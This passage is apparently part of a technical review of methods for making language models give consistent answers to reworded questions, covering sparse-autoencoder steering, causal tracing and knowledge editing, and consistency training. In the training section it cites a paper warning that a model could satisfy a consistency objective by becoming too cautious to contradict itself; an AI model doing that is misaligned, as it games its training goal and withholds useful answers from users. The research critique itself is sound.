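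The LF-Steering paper doesn't compare the method with fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned model in the SCS experiments was about 15 points more accurate on RobustBOOLQ and 10 points on PopQA sport.

### What the formulas select

Taking absolute values discards the direction of each difference. The table shows three hypothetical features in two pairs and lists the activation for the correctly answered wording first.

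| Feature | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Average difference | Average absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 0.4 | 1.0, 0.4 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4, 1.0 | 0.4, 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 1.0, 0.4 | 0.4, 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 |

Suppose feature A is stronger when the model is right, feature B is stronger when it is wrong, and feature C varies with no relation to the answer. LF-Steering would raise all three by the same amount. Using a signed average instead would raise A, lower B and leave C unchanged.

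Features like B are probably common. In a CAA dataset about a model's willingness to accept correction, Mayne and colleagues found that 51.2% of the active features fired more strongly on the negative prompts. They suggested running both prompts through the SAE and subtracting the results, keeping the signs. LF-Steering would only need to drop the absolute value to do this.

The printed selection rule also has a mistake. It selects every feature for which |gᵢ − t| > 0, which means every feature whose average difference isn't exactly t, here 0.1. Even a feature that never differs between wordings would qualify. The experiments probably used the intended rule, gᵢ > t, because accuracy fell when t was raised to 0.25 or more, and changing t would have made almost no difference under the printed rule.

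Pairing a right reply with a wrong one mixes correctness with consistency, but only in the PopQA sets. In the classification sets, if two replies to a yes/no question disagree, one must be right and the other wrong, so the pairs are simply those that disagree. In the PopQA sets, the model can also answer a question wrongly in two different ways, and the method doesn't learn from this kind of inconsistency because the pairing rule excludes it.

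Swapping u and v in every pair would leave g unchanged, so g contains no information about which wording led to the right answer. The large gains in accuracy must come from something else. Raising the selected features may help the model identify what kind of answer the task requires.

LF-Steering also doesn't bring the features of two paraphrases closer together. For example, if a selected feature has an average difference of 0.15, the method raises it by 3 whenever it is active.

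| Activations for two wordings | After steering | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.2 | 3.5 and 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 and 0 | 3.5 and 0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

If both wordings activate the feature, the gap stays the same, as it does with SCS. If only one does, the gap grows. The answers could still become more consistent, because Llama-2 rescales the residual stream before each attention and MLP layer, so a large shift shared by both prompts would make the differences between them relatively smaller. However, this would also shrink the differences that carry meaning.

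### Feature examples and ablations

Yang and colleagues inspected some of the top-ranked features by hand and described two. Feature 15780, from RobustBOOLQ, responds to phrases such as "Kindly answer 'yes' or 'no'", and they labelled it "looking for answer". Feature 26247, from PopQA capital, responds to questions such as "What is Ireland's capital?", and they linked it to questions about locations.

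Both features seem to identify the task rather than the cause of inconsistent answers. Raising feature 15780 might make Llama-2 more likely to reply with a plain yes or no. This would help explain the gain on RobustBOOLQ if the unedited model sometimes replied with neither. Counting such replies before and after steering would test this.

The researchers interpreted each feature using only the dataset they had used to select it, which can also make a label too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation that it responds to every use of "stop" is too broad, but it still gets a high score on a common test because the test mostly checks whether an explanation covers the cases where the feature fires.

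To test whether steering features helps, Yang and colleagues also steered the layer's 4,096 original values directly. Accuracy on RobustBOOLQ was 50.50%, compared with 66.40% for features. But the comparison was unfair if they used the same absolute differences, which always increase the values. This makes little sense for the original values, which can be positive or negative, whereas active SAE features are normally positive. CAA is a better comparison because it keeps the signs of the differences. LF-Steering beat CAA by 12.5 points on RobustBOOLQ and 10.7 on PopQA sport, but by less than 0.2 on PopQA capital.

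Two further ablations on RobustBOOLQ replaced the chosen layer or the chosen features with random ones. Accuracy was 58.40% with a spread of 8.01 for the random layer, and 51.10% with a spread of 16.59 for the random features. The choice of features therefore matters, at least for avoiding worse performance. But the random layer gave slightly higher accuracy than SCS, which suggests that finding the right layer explains only part of the gain.

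The random features had a surprisingly large effect. Only 0.3% of the SAE's features are active at a time, so steering a small random selection would rarely change anything. Either the researchers steered a very large number of features, or they chose from active ones, or the SAE's reconstruction itself altered the answers. Running the SAE without steering would have tested the last explanation.

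The method improved RobustBOOLQ results at every strength tested, from 5 to 50, though the gain shrank at the top of the range. Both the strength and the threshold were chosen using this dataset, and no separate validation set is mentioned, so the RobustBOOLQ results may be somewhat inflated. This doesn't affect the gain on PopQA sport.

The researchers conclude that LF-Steering interferes less with unrelated tasks than the other methods do. With LF-Steering, accuracy rose from 70.0% to 70.6% on news topics and from 88.6% to 89.6% on film reviews. But on the two summarisation sets, LF-Steering changed the ROUGE score more than any other method did, which is a sign of more interference. One score fell from 21.36 to 21.00, and the other rose from 14.28 to 14.90.

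### Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods?

Later research on SAE steering has mostly tested whether it can make a model write about a chosen concept, rather than whether it makes answers consistent. These tests still help show whether increasing a feature's activation has the effect researchers expect.

The dispute began with *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025), which tested 500 concepts on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A judge model gave each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, addressing the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low. Prompting the model to include the concept averaged 0.894, compared with 0.239 for DiffMean, which resembles CAA, and 0.165 for SAE features.

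Choosing the features that best detected each concept didn't improve the score, which was then 0.157. Wu and colleagues blamed the poor result partly on the automatically generated labels they had used to match features to concepts.

Jørgensen and Hansen tested this explanation by matching features to the tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature. On several of the site's forums, SAE steering came close to the AxBench score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Better labels probably account for much of the improvement, but the tags were also simpler than the AxBench concepts, and prompting also scored higher on them and remained ahead of SAE steering. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" that is more useful for research than in production.

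Steering even a well-labelled feature may not have the effect its activity suggests. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares the scores used to find features with the measured effects of steering them. One score, a statistical coefficient, had the opposite sign to the steering effect in 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the test, and its median size was 130 to 400 times that of the effect. Another score, attribution, almost always had the same sign as the effect. LF-Steering selects features by how much their activity differs between prompts, without testing what raising them does.

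SAE steering can still beat a simple instruction on a narrow task. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) used a TopK SAE on Llama-3.1-8B to make the model ask a particular type of question about a topic, such as one about evidence or alternatives. The SAE had 65,536 features, the same number as in LF-Steering.

Morise's method compares how often each feature fires in example questions of different types, then chooses a combination of features that should move the model towards the target type. The calculation allows for overlap between features and can lower a feature as well as raise it. For four of the seven types, more than 90% of the steered questions were of the intended type. Steering did better than an instruction on five types. However, Morise reports steering's best result across many strengths, an advantage the instruction didn't have.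 Fluency also fell as the strength increased.

### Side effects

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models as AxBench. It measured eleven side effects, in areas such as knowledge, mathematics, social bias and refusals. The table shows some results for Gemma-2-9B on English prompts, as changes on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
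|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| DiffMean | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| SAE feature | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

Steering with the SAE feature reduced relevance more than it increased the presence of the concept. A-PSR, which learns its steering directions and varies their strength from token to token, expressed the concept more strongly than prompting but had more side effects. On both models, any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects overall. This held for over 99% of a million random weightings of the eleven measures, but for a smaller share when the weights were concentrated on one or two measures.

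Weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tests. On a test of general knowledge, reversing the steering direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. Yang, Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the steered concept and the unrelated ability share part of their representation. LF-Steering's small gains on news topics and film reviews could likewise be side effects.

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) examined 300 individual features from each of four models. Duan added each feature's direction in many contexts and recorded how the scores for the next token changed. If a feature always has the same effect, these changes should point the same way. In GPT-2-small, the average cosine similarity between each change and the feature's mean change, ignoring sign, was 0.54 to 0.61 for the groups of features tested. In Llama-3.1-8B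 it was only 0.21 to 0.22, so the effect of raising a feature depended heavily on the context.

Features also affect one another because their directions overlap. In the example with three concepts, adding the second concept's direction lowers the scores of the other two by about 0.5 each. Duan found that a feature's properties partly predict this spread before steering. In Llama-3.1-8B, the features predicted to be cleanest disturbed about 26% fewer other features, relative to the size of their effect, than those predicted to be messiest. But their effects were not significantly steadier across contexts. LF-Steering may avoid some of this instability because it raises only features that are already active, whereas Duan also steered features in many contexts where they would not normally be active.

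## Does knowing where a behaviour arises tell you where to intervene?

ROME, SCS and LF-Steering all begin with a search for the part of the model responsible for a behaviour. The search uses causal tracing in ROME and probes in SCS and LF-Steering. All three rely on the assumption that the place where a behaviour shows up is also a good place to change it. Researchers have tested this assumption mostly on single facts, but a study of the medical model MedGemma tested it on consistency.

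### How causal tracing works

Causal tracing compares three runs of a model on the same prompt. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of".

In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researcher saves all the internal vectors. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens before they enter the first layer. The noise hides which building the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.

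The third run starts from the same noisy input, but the researcher overwrites one internal vector with its clean version and lets the model compute the rest. If "Seattle" becomes more probable, that vector carried information about the answer. For a vector at token t and layer l, the effect is

effect(t, l) = P(Seattle | noisy subject, clean vector at t and l) − P(Seattle | noisy subject)

The share of the lost probability that the vector restores is the rise in probability divided by the total drop, 0.923 − 0.001 = 0.922. For instance, if restoring a vector raised the probability from 0.001 to 0.462, the share would be 0.461 / 0.922, or one half. Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a map of where the information travels.

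A single MLP layer adds so little to the residual stream that researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers at once, which makes the map of where a behaviour arises less precise. The Space Needle example restored ten layers, and the main experiments in the same paper restored five.

Before designing ROME, Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL by adding noise to the subject's token embeddings and then restoring individual hidden states. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6, which is why ROME edits an MLP layer there. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If the conjecture is right,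 tracing one fact to one layer does little to show where to edit it.

### Tracing and edit success in GPT-J

Hase and colleagues tested this fact by fact. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly, traced each one, and then used ROME to edit it at nine different layers, one at a time. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

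score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

An edit that raises the new answer from 0.1 to 0.91 scores 0.9.

Many facts had their strongest traces outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit. Some traces peaked in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20, but edits in the usual range still worked. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

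The researchers then fitted regressions to see how much of the variance in edit scores each factor explained. The table gives the percentages for ROME.

| Score | Layer alone | Tracing alone | Layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer on the edited prompt | 94.7 | 1.6 | 94.8 |
| New answer on paraphrases | 27.9 | 0.1 | 30.3 |
| No change for similar subjects | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

The choice of layer explains 94.7% of the variance in ROME's score on the edited prompt, and adding the tracing results raises this by 0.1 percentage points. However, ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from edits failing at that layer, which left little for tracing to explain.

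The paraphrase scores are more relevant to consistency. Tracing explains an extra 2.4 percentage points of their variation, which is still small, and the layer matters much less than it did for the edited prompt. Together, tracing and layer leave about 70% of the variation unexplained. The regression lets the effect of tracing differ from layer to layer, so the extra 2.4 points don't mean that a stronger trace generally leads to better paraphrase scores.

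The edited-prompt result held on zsRE, on GPT-2 XL, and when facts were located by setting activations to zero instead. Most facts could still be spread over so many layers that any edit hits part of them. To check, the researchers looked at the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers and found that tracing added 0.2 points.

### Fact forcing, and why edits work in other layers

Tracing measures what brings an old answer back, whereas ROME writes a new one, so we might expect a poor match between them. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing tasks. With a prompt about the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid, for example, one task makes "Spain" less probable (erasure), another makes it more probable (amplification), and a third writes in the answer the model gave when the name was noisy.

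The fourth task, fact forcing, leaves the noise on the university's name and changes the weights until the model answers "Spain" anyway. No edit can come closer to the third run of causal tracing, and this is the only task where tracing helped noticeably. Adding the tracing result raised the explained variance from 69.7% to 72.4% when the researchers fine-tuned a single layer, and from 63.4% to 66.6% when they fine-tuned five. With ROME, the gain was only 0.3 points. Even for fact forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer would work better than using the traces to choose a layer.

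When the goal was to erase a fact, tracing added at most 0.3 points with any of the four editing methods. This is the more surprising failure, because knowing where a fact is stored ought to help someone remove it.

Their explanation is that information about the answer builds up gradually as each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Many layers could hold a given fact, and training happens to use some of them. ROME's procedure makes overriding easier because it tunes the new value for whichever layer the editor has picked. The explanation also fits the evidence that old answers often survive an edit. However, the researchers note that swapping a transformer's layers around badly damages the model. Layers are therefore not interchangeable in general, so it should matter where new information enters.

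Causal tracing still shows where information about an answer passes through the model. It also drew attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. The researchers don't conclude that causal tracing is useless, and their experiments covered only short English statements of fact and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

### Three wordings, three layers

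*KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for inspecting edits and uses it to trace the same fact under different wordings in GPT-2 XL.

| Prompt | Answer | Layer found by tracing |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | Paris | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | Paris | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | Paris | 20 |
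| The Space Needle is located in downtown | Seattle | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | Seattle | 14 |

The researchers present these few hand-picked cases as a reason for further study, but two of the prompts support a conclusion the paper doesn't draw. "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" and "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" begin with the same words, so every clean vector up to "Tower" is identical in the two prompts, as with ROME's keys. If the traces peak at the subject, the gap between layers 16 and 20 must come from how the model uses the information in the subject's vectors when it processes the rest of each prompt, or from the random noise, rather than from a difference in where it looks up the fact.

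Someone who chose the layer by tracing each prompt could therefore edit the same fact in three different places, depending on the prompt's wording. The choice of layer may not matter much, though. In another of their examples, a ROME edit that changed Elon Musk's birthplace to Germany gave similar results at layer 7, which tracing had identified, and at layer 17, the tool's default.

### Diffusion and audio models

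Tracing has had mixed results in other kinds of model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) studied models that start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. In two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, tracing found the same site as in ordinary language models, the early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token.

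They then moved a four-layer MEMIT edit through each model and compared its success with the strength of the traces. The rank correlation across positions was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream. The traces in Dream were probably sound, because two other ways of locating facts agreed with them almost perfectly (0.98 for both). Edits in Dream kept working in later layers, where the traces had faded.

The 0.98 is consistent with the GPT-J study. Park and Jo compared averages over many facts, which can show that a region of the model is generally suitable for editing. Hase and colleagues tested whether a fact's own trace predicts how well an edit to that fact will work. A method can find a generally suitable region without predicting how well individual edits will work.

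Tracing can also identify the wrong token to edit. In DiffuGPT-m, a smaller diffusion model, the trace was strongest at the subject's first token, but edits there succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 91% at its last token. Park and Jo eventually chose the layers for every model by trying them out.

Chung, Dong and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models*, finding that tracing gives useful guidance. They studied Qwen2-Audio, which answers spoken prompts, and added noise to the part of the audio containing the subject. Traces were strong in the later layers of the audio encoder, which processes sound before the language model receives it. They then edited the three layers with the strongest traces. The table shows their combined editing score (higher is better) for each layer, with the layer number in brackets.

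| Part of the model and word used | Strongest trace | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio encoder, subject's first word | 71.70 (29) | 73.34 (28) | 73.34 (27) |
| Audio encoder, subject's last word | 71.05 (29) | 70.76 (28) | 68.49 (27) |
| Language model, subject's first word | 51.77 (2) | 32.33 (1) | 51.54 (7) |
| Language model, subject's last word | 56.47 (12) | 57.63 (10) | 63.88 (8) |

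The scores follow the order of the traces in only one row, and in the last row the order is reversed. The better evidence is that the subject's first word had stronger traces than its last word in the audio encoder, and edits based on the first word scored higher in all three layers. The comparison doesn't include edits to layers with weak traces, so it can't show that tracing picks good layers.

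### One layer for every fact

If a fact's own trace doesn't help, an editor might as well use the same layer for all facts. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) tested this in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*. They used a corrected version of ROME to edit facts from five datasets at every layer of GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-3-12B. They then compared the best layer for each fact with the single layer that worked best overall, which they call a golden layer.

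Editing one fixed layer, the golden layer, was usually almost as good as editing the best layer for each fact. On zsRE with GPT-2 XL, accuracy on the edited prompts was 99.9% with the golden layer and 100% with the best layer for each fact. The exception was WikiBio, a set of longer biographical texts, where Gemma's accuracy was 85.4% with the golden layer and 93.0% with the best layer for each fact. That gap probably overstates the disadvantage of using a fixed layer, because the researchers picked each fact's best layer after seeing the result at every layer, so some of its advantage will be luck. Golden layers were similar across datasets but were in different parts of different models.

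Trying every layer is slow, so the paper also offers a shortcut called Layer Gradient Analysis (LGA). It takes a sample of questions, each with its old answer and the intended new one. For every layer L, it computes the gradient of the training loss for each answer, which shows how small changes to that layer's weights would affect the answer's probability. It then picks the layer with the largest total dot product:

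golden layer = the L that maximises Σᵢ g_L(question i, old answer) · g_L(question i, new answer)

Suppose a layer has two weights, and its gradients are (2, 1) for the old answer and (1, 1) for the new one. Its score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. If the gradient for the new answer were (−1, 2) instead, the score would be 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0. A high score means that the same weight changes affect both answers strongly and in the same direction. It isn't obvious why this would indicate that an editor can replace one answer with the other, so the main evidence for LGA is its results.

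On GPT-2 XL, editing layers chosen by LGA gave overall scores about 2% higher, in relative terms, than editing layers chosen by causal tracing. LGA was also 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer, while tracing was sometimes no faster. Tracing still beat choosing a layer at random, so its results contain some useful information when averaged over many facts.

The comparison between LGA and random layers also suggests how much the layer matters for paraphrases. The figures are percentage accuracies on zsRE, and those for random layers are averages over three layers.

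| Model | Edited prompt, random | Edited prompt, LGA | Paraphrase, random | Paraphrase, LGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 85.4 | 98.5 | 59.2 | 81.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 95.8 | 96.3 | 81.2 | 89.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 82.0 | 95.4 | 76.9 | 88.0 |

In Llama-2-7B, choosing the layer well raised the score on the edited prompt by half a point and on paraphrases by almost nine points. Someone who tested layers only on the edited prompt could easily have concluded that the choice made little difference.

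### Tracing the effect of wording

The same technique, known as activation patching, can trace a change of wording instead of a fact. The researcher runs the model on two wordings and copies activations from one run into the other. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, did this with political statements that models rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The changes included putting a statement into the passive and moving a phrase to the front ("It is the vaccination certificate that..."). The paper also tested negations and opposites, which should reverse the rating.

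In Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, copying the whole residual stream at the end of the prompt, in the middle-to-late layers, was most effective at restoring the answer to the original wording. Copying only the attention or MLP output was much less effective.

Part of this result is guaranteed. The model computes its rating from the residual stream at the final position, so copying that vector after the last layer must reproduce the original rating exactly, no matter where the model began to process the two wordings differently. The researchers therefore say they found places where patching is sufficient to restore the answer, not where the shift originates. Much of the data also doesn't concern inconsistency, because for the two larger models they patched only negation and opposite pairs where the rating had correctly reversed.

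### Feature 3818 in MedGemma

Sadanandan and Behzadan looked for the source of MedGemma-4B's sensitivity to wording and then checked whether it was the best place for a repair. They began with 158 pairs of questions about chest X-rays in which the model reliably gave opposite answers to two wordings. (Their main test set also has 158 questions, but it is separate.)

They analysed layer 17 with a sparse autoencoder that Google had trained for the underlying Gemma model. According to *PSF-Med*, preliminary experiments had shown that this layer predicted flipped answers best. As with SCS, good prediction doesn't show that the layer causes the flips. For each pair, the researchers subtracted the features at the final token of one wording from those of the other:

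Δf = f(original) − f(paraphrase)

In the pleural effusion case, feature 3818 stood out. It was 0 for "Is there pleural effusion?" and 268 for "Is pleural fluid present?"

To find out what the feature responds to, the researchers asked the model about a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) in a single image, using four questions of each type. The feature averaged 344.5 on questions about whether the finding was present, 0 on questions about ruling it out, and 169.5 on hedged questions such as "Might there be pneumothorax?" They concluded that the feature separates questions about presence from questions about absence.

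That interpretation doesn't explain the case that led them to the feature, because both pleural effusion questions ask about presence and the feature did not activate for one of them. Its activation was also 0 for "Is there evidence of mass?" and 140 for "Can you see a tumor?" The feature's activation clearly depends on phrasing, but nobody has yet described the pattern correctly.

The causal test used activation patching. While the model processed "Is pleural fluid present?", the researchers removed the part of the layer-17 activation that came from the change in feature 3818. The margin between yes and no rose from −0.625 to 2.0, which turned the answer back to yes. The margins for the two wordings had differed by 9.375, so the patch recovered

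(2.0 + 0.625) / 9.375 = 28%

of the gap. Patching ten randomly chosen features recovered 8% on average.

The patch shows that the feature influenced this answer, but the comparison with other features is weak because the researchers chose controls that had barely changed between the two wordings. Removing such a small change should recover almost nothing, so the 8% is puzzling and may mean that the procedure shifts the margin for some other reason. Features that had changed as much as feature 3818 would be fairer controls. The 28% also comes from only one of the 158 question pairs.

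Feature 3818 changed in only three of 30 pairs where the model's answer stayed the same. This would be good evidence if the feature changed in most of the pairs where the answer flipped, but the paper doesn't report how often it did. The researchers describe the analysis as a case study and expect other features and layers to contribute.

### Training different layers of MedGemma

The repair itself was a form of training. Sadanandan and Behzadan added LoRA adapters to layers 15 to 19 because feature 3818 is in layer 17. They trained the adapters on 500 pairs of paraphrased yes/no questions. If p and p′ are the model's probabilities of yes and no for the two wordings, and y is the correct answer, the loss is

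loss = ½[KL(p ‖ p′) + KL(p′ ‖ p)] − log p(y) − log p′(y)

The bracket measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and the last two terms penalise wrong answers. Training on the bracket alone had made the model answer "Yes" to everything. This could happen because the bracket is zero whenever p and p′ are equal, whatever the X-ray shows.

The accuracy terms penalise a collapse into confidently answering yes to everything more than they penalise guessing. Suppose half of the correct answers are yes and half are no. A model that always gives yes a probability of 99% has an average loss of about 4.6 per pair, almost all of it from the questions whose answer is no. A model that always gives yes a probability of 50% has an average loss of about 1.4 per pair.

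With the full loss, the flip rate on the 158 test questions fell from 14.6% to 4.4% (23 flips to 7), and the average margin difference fell from 1.63 to 0.33. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference of three questions that could easily be chance. On PadChest, a Spanish X-ray dataset not used in training, the flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%.

These results show that the training worked, but not that layers 15 to 19 were the right ones to train. To test the choice of layers, the researchers trained adapters in other parts of the model and compared them on 355 validation examples.

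| Layers with adapters | Average margin difference | Reduction | Trainable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.87 | – | – |
| 0 to 10 | 0.26 | 86% | 4.8 million |
| 15 to 19 | 0.38 | 80% | 4.4 million |
| 25 to 33 | 0.70 | 63% | 7.9 million |

The early layers did best, even though the analysis had pointed to layer 17. All three versions removed every flip on this set, so the choice of layers affected only the margins. The researchers suggest that adapters in early layers stop the difference between wordings from developing, whereas later ones correct it after it has developed. Measuring feature 3818 again in the model with early adapters would test this. If the explanation is right, the feature's responses to the two wordings should be more similar than before.

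The gap between 86% and 80% is small, and the comparison has a flaw. The adapters in layers 15 to 19 and 25 to 33 have about 0.88 million weights per layer. At that rate, the adapters in the eleven early layers would have about 9.6 million, twice the number in the table. Either the early adapters had fewer weights per layer or the table is wrong. If the true number is 9.6 million, extra capacity might explain part of the early layers' lead, although the late layers had more weights than the middle ones and still did worse.

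With or without that flaw, locating the feature had little practical benefit. Training anywhere in the model removed the flips on the validation set, and someone who skipped the analysis and trained the early layers would have done at least as well.

### What location evidence can justify

Researchers also often treat a successful edit as proof that they found the right place. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) tested this on truthfulness, the behaviour that inference-time intervention was designed to improve. The study picked 24 attention heads at random and searched for the best adjustment to each. Five of them, adjusted alone, worked as well as an intervention on 16 heads, and none of the five had an accurate probe. An improvement after adjusting a head, in SCS or any other method, therefore doesn't show that the behaviour is located there.

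A patching experiment gives evidence that the model's answer to a particular input depends on a particular activation. This can help explain a failure, as in the pleural effusion case. The experiment doesn't show that the problem starts at that activation, that the same activation matters for other questions, or that changing it is the best repair.

When choosing where to edit, tracing is most useful for shortening the list of candidate layers. Averaged over many facts, it usually identifies a region where edits work, and the editor can then try the layers in and around it. A small sample is enough for this trial. Datta and colleagues chose a layer using 10% of a dataset, and it worked nearly as well on the other 90% as the layer they would have chosen with the full results. The sample should include paraphrases because the best layer for the edited prompt may not be the best for other wordings,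 as the EtCon experiments on Llama-3 showed.

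## When is training, prompting or retrieval a better way to get consistent answers?

The MedGemma experiments showed that training can make a model more consistent even if the developer hasn't found the source of the problem. Developers can also leave the weights alone and have the model choose among several of its own answers, or give it a document that contains the right answer. The best choice depends largely on whether the model has one fact wrong or is generally sensitive to wording.

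### Training a model to agree with itself

Elazar and colleagues tried this on BERT-base in 2021. For each fact, their consistency loss compares the model's predictions under every pair of wordings:

consistency loss = Σ over pairs (n, m) of [KL(Qₙ ‖ Qₘ) + KL(Qₘ ‖ Qₙ)]

total loss = λ × consistency loss + gap-filling loss

Qₙ is the set of probabilities that the model gives to the candidate answers under wording n, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The gap-filling loss is BERT's ordinary training objective, applied to the same sentences. The researchers compared probabilities because the top answer changes in jumps, which gradient descent can't follow. They trained on three relations and tested on 25 others, with these results in percent:

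| Training | Accuracy | Pairs that agree | Right under every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 58.2 | 27.3 |
| Both losses | 47.4 | 64.0 | 33.2 |
| Gap-filling loss only | 46.9 | 60.9 | 30.9 |
| Consistency loss only | 16.9 | 80.8 | 9.1 |
| Dummy model (most common answer) | 24.4 | 100 | 24.4 |

Training on gap-filling alone produced almost half of the gain in agreement, while training on the consistency loss alone made the model less accurate than the dummy baseline. The improved model also did no better than the original on reworded questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test.

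Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that training for consistency generally needs a second term to rule out trivial solutions. One of their general forms is

maximise ℒ(θ) + λ E[φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)]

where ℒ rewards good individual answers, and φ is 0 if the answers y₁ and y₂ fit together and −1 if they don't. For paraphrases, fitting together means having the same meaning. For two statements that contradict each other, it means getting opposite verdicts, so the same objective also covers some of the logical failures that follow an edit. The paper warns that a model could satisfy φ by becoming too cautious to contradict itself.

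### RoParQ's gains on small models

*RoParQ* trains models to compare wordings in their written reasoning. Each training example contains a multiple-choice question and a paraphrase. Models are instructed to restate the question, write their own paraphrase and check that they would choose the same option. The study used LoRA to train on 2,194 general-knowledge questions and 4,998 maths questions. The table gives accuracy in percent and the benchmark's consistency score, XParaCon, before and after training. Because the score is logarithmic, each extra point means the average spread between wordings is halved.

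| Model | Knowledge, accuracy | Knowledge, XParaCon | Maths, accuracy | Maths, XParaCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1 → 79.8 | 2.19 → 2.63 | 73.8 → 68.5 | 1.92 → 2.32 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.7 → 73.5 | 2.66 → 2.85 | 34.4 → 40.5 | 2.73 → 2.62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.2 → 82.1 | 2.85 → 2.92 | 94.2 → 95.1 | 4.49 → 4.86 |

Llama gained the most on general knowledge, but the choice of questions exaggerates its gain. The benchmark includes only questions on which the original Llama-3.1-8B did reliably well under some wordings but not others. Almost any change to that model would make it look more consistent on them. Mistral and Qwen were not used to select the questions, and they gained much less.

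On general knowledge, none of the tuned models matched the untuned models one size up in their families, which scored from 3.12 to 3.22, although the paper describes the tuned models as comparable to much larger ones. Qwen3-4B beat Qwen3-30B in maths, but it had also done so before training. The study tuned no model above 8 billion parameters, so it can't show whether larger models would benefit.

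### Harder paraphrases

A model learns little from a paraphrase that barely changes a question's wording. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu et al., 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write harder paraphrases. The reward is higher when a paraphrase differs from the others in its group and causes a separate answering model to get a question wrong that it previously got right. A paraphrase that changes the question's meaning gets no reward.

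Even GPT-5 was vulnerable to these paraphrases. On SimpleQuestions, a single paraphrase turned 9.9% of its right answers wrong, and at least one of five paraphrases did so for 26.0%. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 34.8% and 71.1%. These rates may be somewhat too high because the same judge model checked meaning in both training and testing, so the generator may have learned to change the meaning in ways the judge misses.

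In a separate small experiment, Yu and colleagues used the paraphrases to fine-tune an answering model, Qwen3-8B. The share of SimpleQuestions items it got right under every paraphrase rose from 6.1% to 16.9%, while the share it got right under at least one fell from 38.3% to 35.4%. On PopQA, which wasn't used for training, the first share rose from 3.8% to 8.1% and the second fell from 24.3% to 23.0%. The model seems to have become more consistent without learning many new facts. The experiment didn't include a model trained on ordinary paraphrases, so it doesn't establish that the harder ones were necessary.

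### Asking the model to choose

Prompting can help when a model can produce the right answer but doesn't give it under every wording. *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method called ask-to-choose. An auxiliary model rewrites the question in four ways, such as by using synonyms or changing the sentence structure. The main model answers each version. It then receives each version again with a list of candidate answers and a "don't know" option, and picks the one that seems most correct.

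The table shows TruthfulQA results before and after. Agreement is the score from a model that checks whether one answer entails another, and accuracy is word overlap with reference answers.

| Model | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 35.5 → 84.4 | 42.1 → 41.0 |
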